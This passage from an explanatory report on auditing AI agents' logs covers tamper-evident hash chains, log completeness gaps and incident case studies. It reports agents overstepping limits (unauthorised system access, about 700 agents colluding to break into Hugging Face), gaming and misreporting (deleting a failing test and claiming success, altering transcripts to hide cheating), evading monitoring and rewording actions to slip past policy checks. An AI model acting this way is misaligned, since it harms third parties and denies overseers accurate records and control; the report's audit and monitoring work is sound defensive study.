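| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, duties postponed | Technical documentation, assigned overseers | Automatic, kept at least six months | Provider's tests before sale | Must report serious ones |
| Local Law 144 | Law in force | Published summary, notice to candidates | None | Yearly bias audit | None |
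| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Policy, risk and impact assessments | At least while in use | Organisation decides | Plan for telling users |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary standard | Policies, access limits | Basic activity | Outside tests, mostly quarterly | Response plans |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft | Dataset and model templates | None | None of its own | None |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft | None | None | Evaluation guidance | None |
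| AIMS | Draft | Policy with version numbers | Seven minimum items | None | Record of remedies |

None of these texts requires an operator to keep incidents below a certain level or to publish how many its agents have caused. An operator could comply with all of them while its agents did more harm each year, as long as it reported the serious cases.

### An evidence export for one email

An evidence export for a single run of an agent is fairly short. Zhao's sample record of the properly approved email shows what the agent's own log might contribute:

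| Field | Entry | Question it answers | In the AIMS minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Which entries in other logs belong to this email? | Yes |
| Agent | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | Which software acted? | Yes, but not the version |
| Subject | Alvarez's account | For whom did it act? | Yes |
| Tool | Send email | What kind of action was it? | Yes |
| Recipient | An outside address | Where did the file go? | No |
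| Attachment hash | Begins 9f2c | Exactly which file was it? | No |
| Grant | g-5531 | Which approval covers the email? | Only the decision |
| Issuer | The authorisation server | Who can confirm the approval? | No |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 | When did the agent act? | Yes |

The export should also include the matching entries from the authorisation server and the mail gateway, the version of P-7 in force that day and the list of tools the agent could use. Here, the list would show that the agent could email any address, a risk that an auditor would miss if they saw only the log of approved emails.

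The record of the email to the press shows the chat confirmation described earlier in place of the grant and issuer. The confirmation also shows Alvarez's account and a time, so the export needs to label confirmations and grants differently.

An auditor can usually use these records to work out which agent sent which file, to whom, when and under what approval. The records do not show why the agent chose that file or recipient. If the agent had written to the press because of instructions hidden in a client's document, the log entry would look the same. To investigate the cause, the firm would also have to keep the agent's instructions and the text it read. AIUC recommends keeping inputs and retrieved content, and advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

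The export also contains nothing about harm. A firm could add a field that links an email to any later complaint, refund or breach report. AIUC suggests that financial institutions classify incidents and near misses by cause, consequence and the control that limited the loss. This would be among the cheapest changes to make, and after a year or two the firm could see which controls had prevented harm.

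Vendors mostly sell a different addition to logs, proof that nobody has altered them. The security company Data443 gives an example report in which all 1,284,902 entries pass an integrity check. Prediction Guard's *Audit log implementation for AI systems* (2026) promotes software that keeps logs inside the customer's own systems, under the customer's control. This helps protect confidential data, but an auditor would also want a record that the customer does not control.

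## What an agent's log can and cannot prove

Vendors of tamper-proof logs sell *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered or removed an entry since the system wrote it. An auditor also needs *completeness*, meaning that the system wrote an entry for every relevant event. A log can have one without the other. Integrity is easy to provide with methods that are decades old, but completeness is much harder to establish. Several of the gaps that researchers have found in agents' logs are failures of completeness.

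### A chain of three entries

The usual way to protect integrity is a *hash chain*, built from the fingerprints described earlier. Nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. In a chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, give the formula as, in effect:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

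Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is the hash function. Suppose the document agent logs three emails. The hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent a contract to the outside lawyer | 0000 | 7b1e |
| 2 | Sent a client's file to the press | 7b1e | c4d0 |
| 3 | Sent an invoice to the outside lawyer | c4d0 | 19af |

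Someone at the firm now changes "the press" in entry 2 to "the outside lawyer". An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets e852 instead of c4d0, so the change is obvious. If the person also replaces c4d0 with e852, entry 2 matches its hash, but entry 3 still lists c4d0 as the previous hash. To hide that, the person has to replace c4d0 there too, which changes entry 3's hash from 19af to 5d77.

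In a longer log, the person would have to recompute every later entry, but a computer can do this quickly. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype checks about 126,000 entries a second, so checking a chain of 1.3 million entries takes about ten seconds, and rewriting the chain shouldn't take much longer. Many logs also carry a digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. That stops outsiders from forging entries, but the firm that runs the agent usually holds the key and can sign the new version too.

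### Who holds the checkpoint

The rewritten chain is consistent, so nobody can detect the change from the chain alone. An outsider can detect it with a *checkpoint*, a copy of the log's latest hash saved on an earlier date. If the auditor received 19af before the change, a log whose third entry now ends in 5d77 can't be the same log. Kodathala (2026) concedes in *aiAuthZ* that a rewrite of that system's whole log could be detected only by comparing it with a checkpoint held elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that people must still trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

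The auditor can tell from the checkpoint that something changed, but would need an earlier copy of the log to find out which entry. A checkpoint also exposes deletions from the end of the log. Without a checkpoint, the firm could delete entry 3, and the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the firm sends one every midnight, it can still rewrite any entry made since the last midnight. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that nobody knows when the system keeping the log will start falsifying it, so outside auditors have to keep checking that the current log is consistent with the version they saw before.

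Frequent checkpoints are affordable. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) published checkpoints on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change them. Covering 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. The document agent sends about 400 emails a month. At that price, a checkpoint for every 100 emails would cost about a cent a month, but the firm could rewrite up to a week's entries before the next checkpoint. A checkpoint after every email would cost about 92 cents a month. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust. If they have, an ordinary timestamping service may be simpler.

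A dishonest operator could also keep two chains, one for the auditor and one for the client, and give each party checkpoints that match the chain it sees. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a known defence, in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

### Events nobody wrote down

None of this reveals the email to the press if the agent never logged it. The chain would contain two accurate entries, every hash and checkpoint would match, and the auditor would correctly conclude that nobody had altered the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder is not meant to produce a complete log.

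Numbering events can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witnesses that number each event at the points an agent must pass through to act, such as a tool call. If the numbers jump from 41 to 43, an entry is missing. But an email sent by a route without a witness never gets a number, so the numbering shows no gap.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records in an agent's log. They studied *harnesses*, the software that passes messages between an AI model and its tools and usually also writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

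Logs can also lose events without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model makes several at once, SWE-agent rejects them, prompts the model again, and saves neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs with an OpenAI model, the log lacked tool calls the model had made. The rejected calls never ran, so they did no damage, but an investigator would not learn from the log that the agent had attempted them.

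Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. They also had an AI model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

An agent framework may have a good event recorder that much of its own code doesn't use. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source framework with a central event recorder. Of its 200 source files, 68 bypassed the recorder and wrote log messages directly. Those messages may still exist somewhere, but an auditor who exported only the central record would miss them.

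Some logs also include things that never happened. In 45 real coding sessions, Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes that agents requested, or 1.1%, never succeeded. A log that records changes when the agent requests them would show all 40 as done. Agents also marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files, and in 58% of cases nothing had checked the work between the edit and the claim. A "task complete" entry may accurately record what the agent reported even if the task is not complete.

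### The Copilot gap

In 2025, audit logs for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's files, were sometimes incomplete. According to Microsoft's documentation, these logs include references to the files Copilot accessed. But Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how, with certain requests, Copilot would summarise a file without leaving the expected record that it had opened it.

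Pistachio, a security company, called the resulting log empty. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that Copilot still logged the conversation but left out the file's name. The difference hardly matters to somebody trying to find out who read a leaked document, because a search for the document would miss that conversation either way.

Pistachio reported the problem in July 2025. Microsoft rated it "important", one level below "critical", and completed a fix on 17 August. Microsoft did not issue a public vulnerability number, saying that customers had nothing to install. It also told Pistachio that it did not plan to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher had described the same problem at a security conference in August 2024, so logs may have been missing file names for a year or more.

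Office 365 IT Pros tried one such request after the fix, and the audit record listed the files. This result is reassuring about new entries, but customers who had not heard about the problem had no reason to doubt their old ones. It is unclear how many entries were affected. Pistachio had found the problem by accident and so believed that most organisations using Copilot had incomplete logs, but it had no count. A hash chain would not have revealed the missing names, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded.

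### A claim that records can settle

When an auditor has several imperfect records, it helps to decide in advance what they would have to show. Zhao argues that a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
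- the rule for reaching a verdict

The document agent's firm states that "a person approves every external email", which specifies none of these. Zhao's version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of P-7. The agent's own log, the authorisation server's list of grants, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries would together show whether this is true. Zhao's claim is narrower than the firm's because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A client can see these limits in Zhao's version but not in the original.

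Agreeing first on what counts as approval also prevents arguments later. Otherwise, once the email to the press was discovered, the firm could decide that a confirmation in the chat window had counted as approval.

There are three possible verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one email broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every email and each one complied. In any other case it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that is missing. Zhao's constructed case shows how this works. The first three emails appeared earlier, and the fourth is new:

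| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Sent, names a grant | Matching grant | Matching delivery | Met P-7 |
| tx-23, to the press | Sent, chat confirmation only | No grant, log complete | Matching delivery | Violated P-7 |
| tx-31 | Sent, names no grant | Log for that hour lost | Not described | Undecidable |
| An extra email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

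Neither the press email nor tx-31 has a surviving grant, yet the findings differ. A missing grant shows that nobody approved an email only if the server's log is complete for the period when somebody could have approved it. For tx-31, the log was incomplete. Zhao would report the lost log as a fault, separately from the verdict.

The extra email is the hardest to explain. The agent's log lists three emails and the gateway lists four, even though the agent's log has a valid signature and an unbroken hash chain. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, somebody may have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent it.

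The press email alone contradicts the claim about March. Without it, the other two would still make the claim undecidable, as would a single unresolved email even if the other 399 were properly matched. This standard is much stricter than the "reasonable assurance" of a SOC 2 report, and Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and the question of how much error matters. A firm that can't meet that standard could make a weaker claim, for example that at least 99% of the emails met P-7, and support it with a random sample of deliveries.

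### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Zhao adds three conditions for claims about agents and proves that a claim can't be supported without them. The proofs all compare two histories that would leave the same evidence:

| | Emails the agent sent | Agent's log | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | A and B, both approved | A and B | Yes |
| History 2 | A and B, both approved, and C, unapproved | A and B | No |

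An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both histories and has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". To tell the histories apart, the auditor needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the gateway's, which would show a delivery for email C only in the second history.

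An agent's log alone also cannot prove that an employee approved sending a particular file to a particular recipient, because the agent's interface could have logged a confirmation that nobody gave. A server's record of approvals may not prove it either if it omits the details, since a grant that reads "send email" could have been meant for a different recipient. The approval therefore has to be recorded outside the agent's control, and the record has to include the recipient and the file.

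The remaining condition is that an auditor must check completeness separately from integrity. The entries for A and B are the same in both histories, so their hashes, signatures and checkpoints are the same too. Email C has no entry to sign, so better cryptography on the agent's log can't distinguish the two histories.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway helps only if every email has to pass through it, and the calendar invitations in the earlier example would not. The proofs also assume that the independent records are accurate, and that the agent's log may omit actions but never lists actions that didn't happen. The failed file changes in Khan and Kumar K S's data show that real logs don't always satisfy the second assumption. An auditor should therefore not rely on the agent's log alone to conclude that the agent broke the policy, since the log might list an email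 that was never sent. This isn't a problem for the press email, because the gateway also logged its delivery.

The method also doesn't work for every policy. An auditor can't tell from the fields in a log whether a document "discloses no identifying information", because that takes judgement. Zhao has not tested how well auditors do with the method, but proposes creating records with known violations, deleting some of them, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

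### What each entry needs

Zhao's method builds on an earlier framework from an overlapping group of researchers. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five properties that an agent's records need before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The examples here apply them to the document agent:

| Property | Question for the auditor | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
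| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log shows an email but not its recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone tell whether it complied? | The log has no field for the approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not who gave it the task |
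| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone at the firm can edit it |

Suppose a policy check blocks an email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the approval was routine or the agent had reworded the email to get around the check.

Nian and colleagues also prove that one missing field can make a policy impossible to check, no matter how many events the log contains. For example, no one can check P-7 with a log that never includes recipients.

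The framework grades a log's integrity from 0 to 3. A log gets 0 if anyone can change it unnoticed, 1 if the system allows entries to be added but not changed or deleted, 2 if it has a hash chain, and 3 if it also has signatures that outsiders can verify. A vendor that advertises only this grade has answered just one of the auditor's five questions. A log with a grade of 3 could still omit half of the agent's emails, which the framework would count as a failure of action recoverability.

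Keeping good records adds very little delay. Aegis is software that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Nian and colleagues report that over 1,000 calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. Users would not notice this, because an AI model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The Aegis figures exclude the time a person takes to approve something, which would be far longer for P-7.

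### What a second record finds

To test independent recording on coding agents, Dai and colleagues kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A harness can't avoid these recording points, because it has to call the model for instructions and act on the computer to get anything done.

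A short program then compared the two logs. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the harness's log were inventions or alterations.

To test this, the researchers changed one item in each of many logs and mixed these with unaltered ones. In the cleanest test, they fixed all the rules before the runs, and the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it is less convincing because, with the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. That number fell to one only after they had seen the logs and added more exceptions.

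Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. Without it, one AI model flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones. Another caught 85% of altered logs but also flagged 42% of unaltered ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote of three, did worse than any of the models, flagging 37% of altered logs and 10% of unaltered ones. An auditor who reads an agent's log and finds nothing odd has therefore learned little about whether somebody changed it.

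The ledger can also record false results. In one experiment, the researchers made a harness change a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The ledger's record of the conversation therefore showed a pass, but its record of the programs that ran included a code showing that the test had failed, which exposed all 11 false results. Similarly, for the document agent, a gateway's record of actual deliveries is better evidence than a second copy of the agent's conversations.

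The operator controls the ledger too, and could rewrite both logs to match. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which were identical to the ledger's. A client or auditor could ask for the same check, if the provider keeps copies and agrees to share them. The experiments covered 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. An agent that handles email, calendars and payments for months has many more ways to act, and each would need its own second record.

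### Estimating how much is missing

No test can prove that a log is complete, but a firm with a second record of the same events can estimate how much is missing by comparing the two. Suppose that in one month the agent's log lists 380 emails, the email gateway lists 390, and 370 appear in both. The agent's log then includes 370 of the gateway's 390, or about 95%.

Emails may also be missing from both records. Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals, and estimate the total from how many they catch twice. If the two records miss emails independently of each other, the total is roughly:

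380 × 390 ÷ 370 ≈ 400.5

The two records together contain 400 different emails, so probably no more than one or two are missing from both. But if both logs sit on the same storage system, one failure could erase the same hour from each, and the estimate would be too low. An email that bypasses the gateway may bypass the agent's log too. The ten emails that appear only in the agent's log also need investigating, because the gateway may have missed them or the agent may have tried and failed to send them.

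A firm without a second record can plant harmless actions and check whether they appear in the log. Suppose it has the agent send 300 test emails, and the log includes all of them. If the log misses a share *p* of emails at random, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest miss rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time solves:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the log misses no more than about 1% of such emails. At 400 emails a month, about four a month could still be missing. If the log had missed one of the 300, the upper limit would be about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 test emails with none missing.

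This holds only if the planted actions resemble the real ones. Three hundred ordinary requests to Copilot could all have produced proper log entries, because the gap appeared only with requests of a certain kind. Suppose 2% of real requests are of that kind and none of them are logged. A test without such requests would put the miss rate below 1% when it is 2%. If the firm instead copied 300 real requests at random, the chance of including none of that kind would be only about 0.2%.

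The test emails should therefore include retries, failed attempts, simultaneous actions and every route by which email can leave the firm. They should be spread over weeks, since a log that loses an hour of records during a storage migration may work perfectly on the afternoon of the test. Like an auditor, the team that runs the agent shouldn't know which emails are tests.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a simple version of this test. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions it logs in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers created an agent, carried out several of these actions, and waited 24 hours for the log entries. Four kinds of action left no entry: sharing an agent, publishing it, changing how its users sign in, and changing the settings for its detailed log. Somebody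 with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and switched off its record of conversations, and the audit log would have shown neither change.

Microsoft rated this "important" too, and by October it had fixed all four. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two were missing again. Those two still appeared only some of the time when Datadog published its findings in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A company that tested its log only in October would have found nothing wrong, so companies should repeat these tests on a schedule and whenever the agent, its tools or the logging software changes.

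## Whether logging reduces the harm agents do

A log reduces harm only if it changes what somebody does. If the document agent's log is complete and unaltered but nobody at the firm opens it, the newspaper still has the client's file and the client still doesn't know. The firm could use the log to stop the agent partway through, limit the damage afterwards or fix the fault so that it doesn't happen again. People might also be more careful because they know there will be a record.

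Employers use records of their employees' work in all of these ways. But an employee usually works slowly enough for a colleague to step in, while an agent can finish within seconds. An agent also has no job to lose, while an employee may follow the rules for fear of being fired.

### Stopping an agent partway through

In Zhao's example, the mail gateway delivered an email one second after the agent logged it. Nobody can read a log entry and step in that quickly, so a reviewer will nearly always see the log too late to stop a single email, payment or deletion.

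In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after the review began, so faster software would have saved at most 15 minutes.

Rein, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, observes that agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, so their logs contain plenty of evidence of it. Rein warns that this may not last, and recommends protecting logging and monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

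### Limiting the damage afterwards

When the log is too late to stop an action, it may still help the firm to undo some of the damage. How much it helps depends on four shares:

harm avoided = share of harmful actions recorded × share reviewed in time × share recognised × share of damage still avoidable

Each share applies to whatever is left after the one before it. For illustration, suppose the log records 90% of harmful actions, somebody reviews half of those in time, the reviewer recognises 60% of the ones reviewed, and the firm can still avoid 30% of the damage from those. The result is:

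0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.081

The firm avoids about 8% of the harm. These values are invented, but the formula is useful for comparing improvements:

| Improvement | Harm avoided |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1% |
| The log records every harmful action | 9.0% |
| The reviewer recognises every harmful action | 13.5% |
| Somebody reviews every entry in time | 16.2% |
| All the damage is still avoidable | 27.0% |

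A perfect log would add less than one percentage point to the share of harm avoided. Even with a perfect reviewer, it could avoid only 30% of the harm, because the other 70% has already happened or can no longer be prevented.

The shares should be calculated from damage rather than the number of actions. If the log misses 10% of harmful actions but those cause half the damage, the first share is 0.5 and the firm avoids only 4.5% of the harm.

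How long a firm has to undo the harm depends on the action. If a bank can recall a payment for 24 hours, a weekly review will catch only about one wrong payment in seven in time, while a daily review could catch nearly all of them. The firm can restore a deleted folder for as long as it keeps a backup. But it can't take back a file that a journalist has already read, so for the email to the press, the share caught in time may be close to zero however quickly somebody reads the log.

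### Whether anybody reads the logs

There is little direct evidence on how often organisations review their logs, but many struggle even to organise the reviews. When HITRUST certifies an organisation that falls short of a requirement, it may ask for a plan to correct the weakness. Periodic log review had the fourth-highest number of these plans of any requirement in 2025, and the third-highest in 2024.

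Those organisations may still have read their logs every day, because the requirement is to specify how often staff review them, how they document the reviews and who is qualified to do them. A firm could also meet the requirement with a written schedule that staff ignore. HITRUST publishes only the ranking, so the number of organisations that fell short is unknown. But reviews of user access and of suppliers' service agreements ranked first and second, so three of the top four requirements were for regular reviews.

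Keeping a log doesn't make an agent check its own work. Khan and Kumar K S studied coding sessions that all left detailed transcripts. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and they estimate that 23.4% of these ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

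Almost anything counted as a check, including running the program or opening the page in a browser, and only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. Failed checks counted too, so the share of episodes that ended without a *successful* check may be higher. But the developer may have tested some of the work by hand, which the transcripts would not show. The sessions all came from one developer using one product, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

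The same transcripts give some idea of how long an agent's work may wait for a person to check it. The developer returned to a session after more than half an hour away 195 times, and the median of those absences was two and a half hours. A check after that long is soon enough to catch a bug before anyone uses the code, but too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

Even someone who reads the record promptly may miss the problem. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and a team at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. The agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and, by a separate measure, evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a failing test it was supposed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests, so a reviewer who read only its summary would have found nothing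 wrong.

Problems may become harder to recognise. The British government's AI Security Institute tested new models and reports that several properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

The volume of records is another difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

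The record of the January case therefore existed for about seven months before anybody noticed what was in it and Anthropic could notify the affected organisation. In all four cases, a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. Blocking that connection would have prevented the access without anybody reading a transcript.

Logs can also create a risk. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions, partly because agents repeated secrets in their own messages. A firm that keeps every transcript for years should first remove any secrets, because someone who steals the log may otherwise get them too.

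### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left extensive evidence, so the attack is a good example of what records can and can't do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. It established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

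The records also changed the explanation of why the agents broke in. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed that motive.

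The investigation had limits that more logging would not have solved. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. A small part of the agents' communication was also missing from the data.

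OpenAI's own technical report covers what happened before and after the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents' messages, but they decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
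| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face and begins containment |

Before the attack, the main failure was that staff did not recognise what the evidence meant. On 27 June they had an alert, investigated it and found the message board, but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. A more complete log would probably not have changed that decision. A rule that automatically stops the test after such an alert might have changed the outcome, but it would also cause some unnecessary interruptions.

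OpenAI detected the attack itself six days after the compromise ended. By then the agents had downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. OpenAI could still warn Hugging Face and get exposed passwords and keys replaced, which may have prevented further damage, but it could not undo the download.

OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. These guardrails were not running during the test, partly because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

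### Fixing the fault

A log may do the most good when the same fault keeps causing harm. Suppose a fault makes the document agent send one unapproved email a month. If the firm uses the log to find and fix the fault after the second email, it prevents the other ten that year, or 83%, though this doesn't help the first two clients. Fixing faults found in the log can prevent a single catastrophic mistake only if a smaller incident gives a warning first.

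One advantage agents have over employees is that a firm can change an agent's instructions or permissions and the change applies to every copy at once. A supplier can do the same for all its customers. Punishing an agent for last month's email, by contrast, is pointless if it starts each task with no memory of the last one. The log helps the firm choose the new instruction or permission, which then prevents the harm.

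The fix has to deal with the cause. In early July OpenAI closed the routes that its agents had used and removed a shared password from new tests. A day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way to exchange messages. Some still had impossible tasks and therefore a reason to cheat. OpenAI had also trained its internal research model while agents could use the earlier message board, and the model may have picked up the habit then. If so, the delay in acting on the May evidence made the problem harder to fix.

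Anthropic's response to its own incidents is less conclusive. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution. It also found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer models, and suggests that changes in training are responsible. If that is right, the improvement began before anyone studied these transcripts, so studying them can't have caused it.

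According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Logging and investigation would help most if companies shared their findings, because a company could then learn of a fault from another company and fix it before its own agents caused harm.

### Making people more careful

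Agents that know they are being watched can respond by hiding misconduct, whereas a worker who knows that the manager reads the log may work more carefully. The agents in the Hugging Face attack mistakenly believed that the test's scoring system would check their transcripts for cheating. They looked for ways to fake or erase the evidence instead of giving up on cheating. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in about 7% of the transcripts.

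The alterations were small. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes them as easy to notice. It says the agents were not seen to change the original records behind the transcripts and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But the alterations show that an agent with a strong incentive to pass a test may treat the log as another obstacle, which is one more reason to make sure agents cannot alter it.

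The firm that runs the agent can be fined, be sued or lose customers, so a log has a better chance of making the firm careful. The factory inspections discussed earlier suggest that outside scrutiny can change how firms behave. No study appears to have measured whether firms that log their agents' actions take more care. Some may take less care if they think that having a log means they have dealt with the risk.

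Outside scrutiny also depends on what the firm discloses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that its models pursue harmful goals and describes how the company monitors their internal use. It separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. These distinctions matter because the last share in the formula is zero once an irreversible harm has happened.

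In October 2026, METR reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

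Someone with only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Jurkovic and colleagues also had a limited view, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing. A customer who gets an agent's monitoring statistics from the company that runs it is in an even weaker position, and should at least ask for examples of what the monitoring missed.

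### Logging and blocking in the same experiment

Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff in the laboratory study *Intent Drift at SME Scale*. An AI agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main version, only 14 of the 415 invented contacts in the database met all three conditions. In Hong Kong, using someone's personal data for direct marketing without consent is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

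While the agent worked, a manager who wanted to reach more people sent it up to six messages. In one, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day". The manager never told the agent in these messages to ignore a condition, and never named a group it should not contact.

Voroshilov gave some agents instructions that stated the three conditions. Others were told only that they helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, which Voroshilov considers typical of small firms. The experiment then added up to four controls to the vague version:

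- a statement of the task and its conditions, repeated at every turn
- a limit on the contact search, so that the agent could not retrieve ineligible people
- a log comparing what the agent was authorised to do with what it did
- a check before each email that refused ineligible recipients

Each row below covers 15 runs with the model deepseek-chat and all six messages from the manager:

| Instructions | Added controls | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
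|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | None | 15 | 4 |
| Vague | None | 15 | 13 |
| Vague | All four | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | All except the search limit | 11 | 0 |
| Vague | Only the log and the check | 15 | 0 |

Stating the conditions made a large difference. If stating them had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 13 would arise by chance in only about 1 in 400 experiments. In the worst run, the agent with vague instructions emailed 220 people, of whom 206 were ineligible. The firm had no proof of consent for 131 of them.

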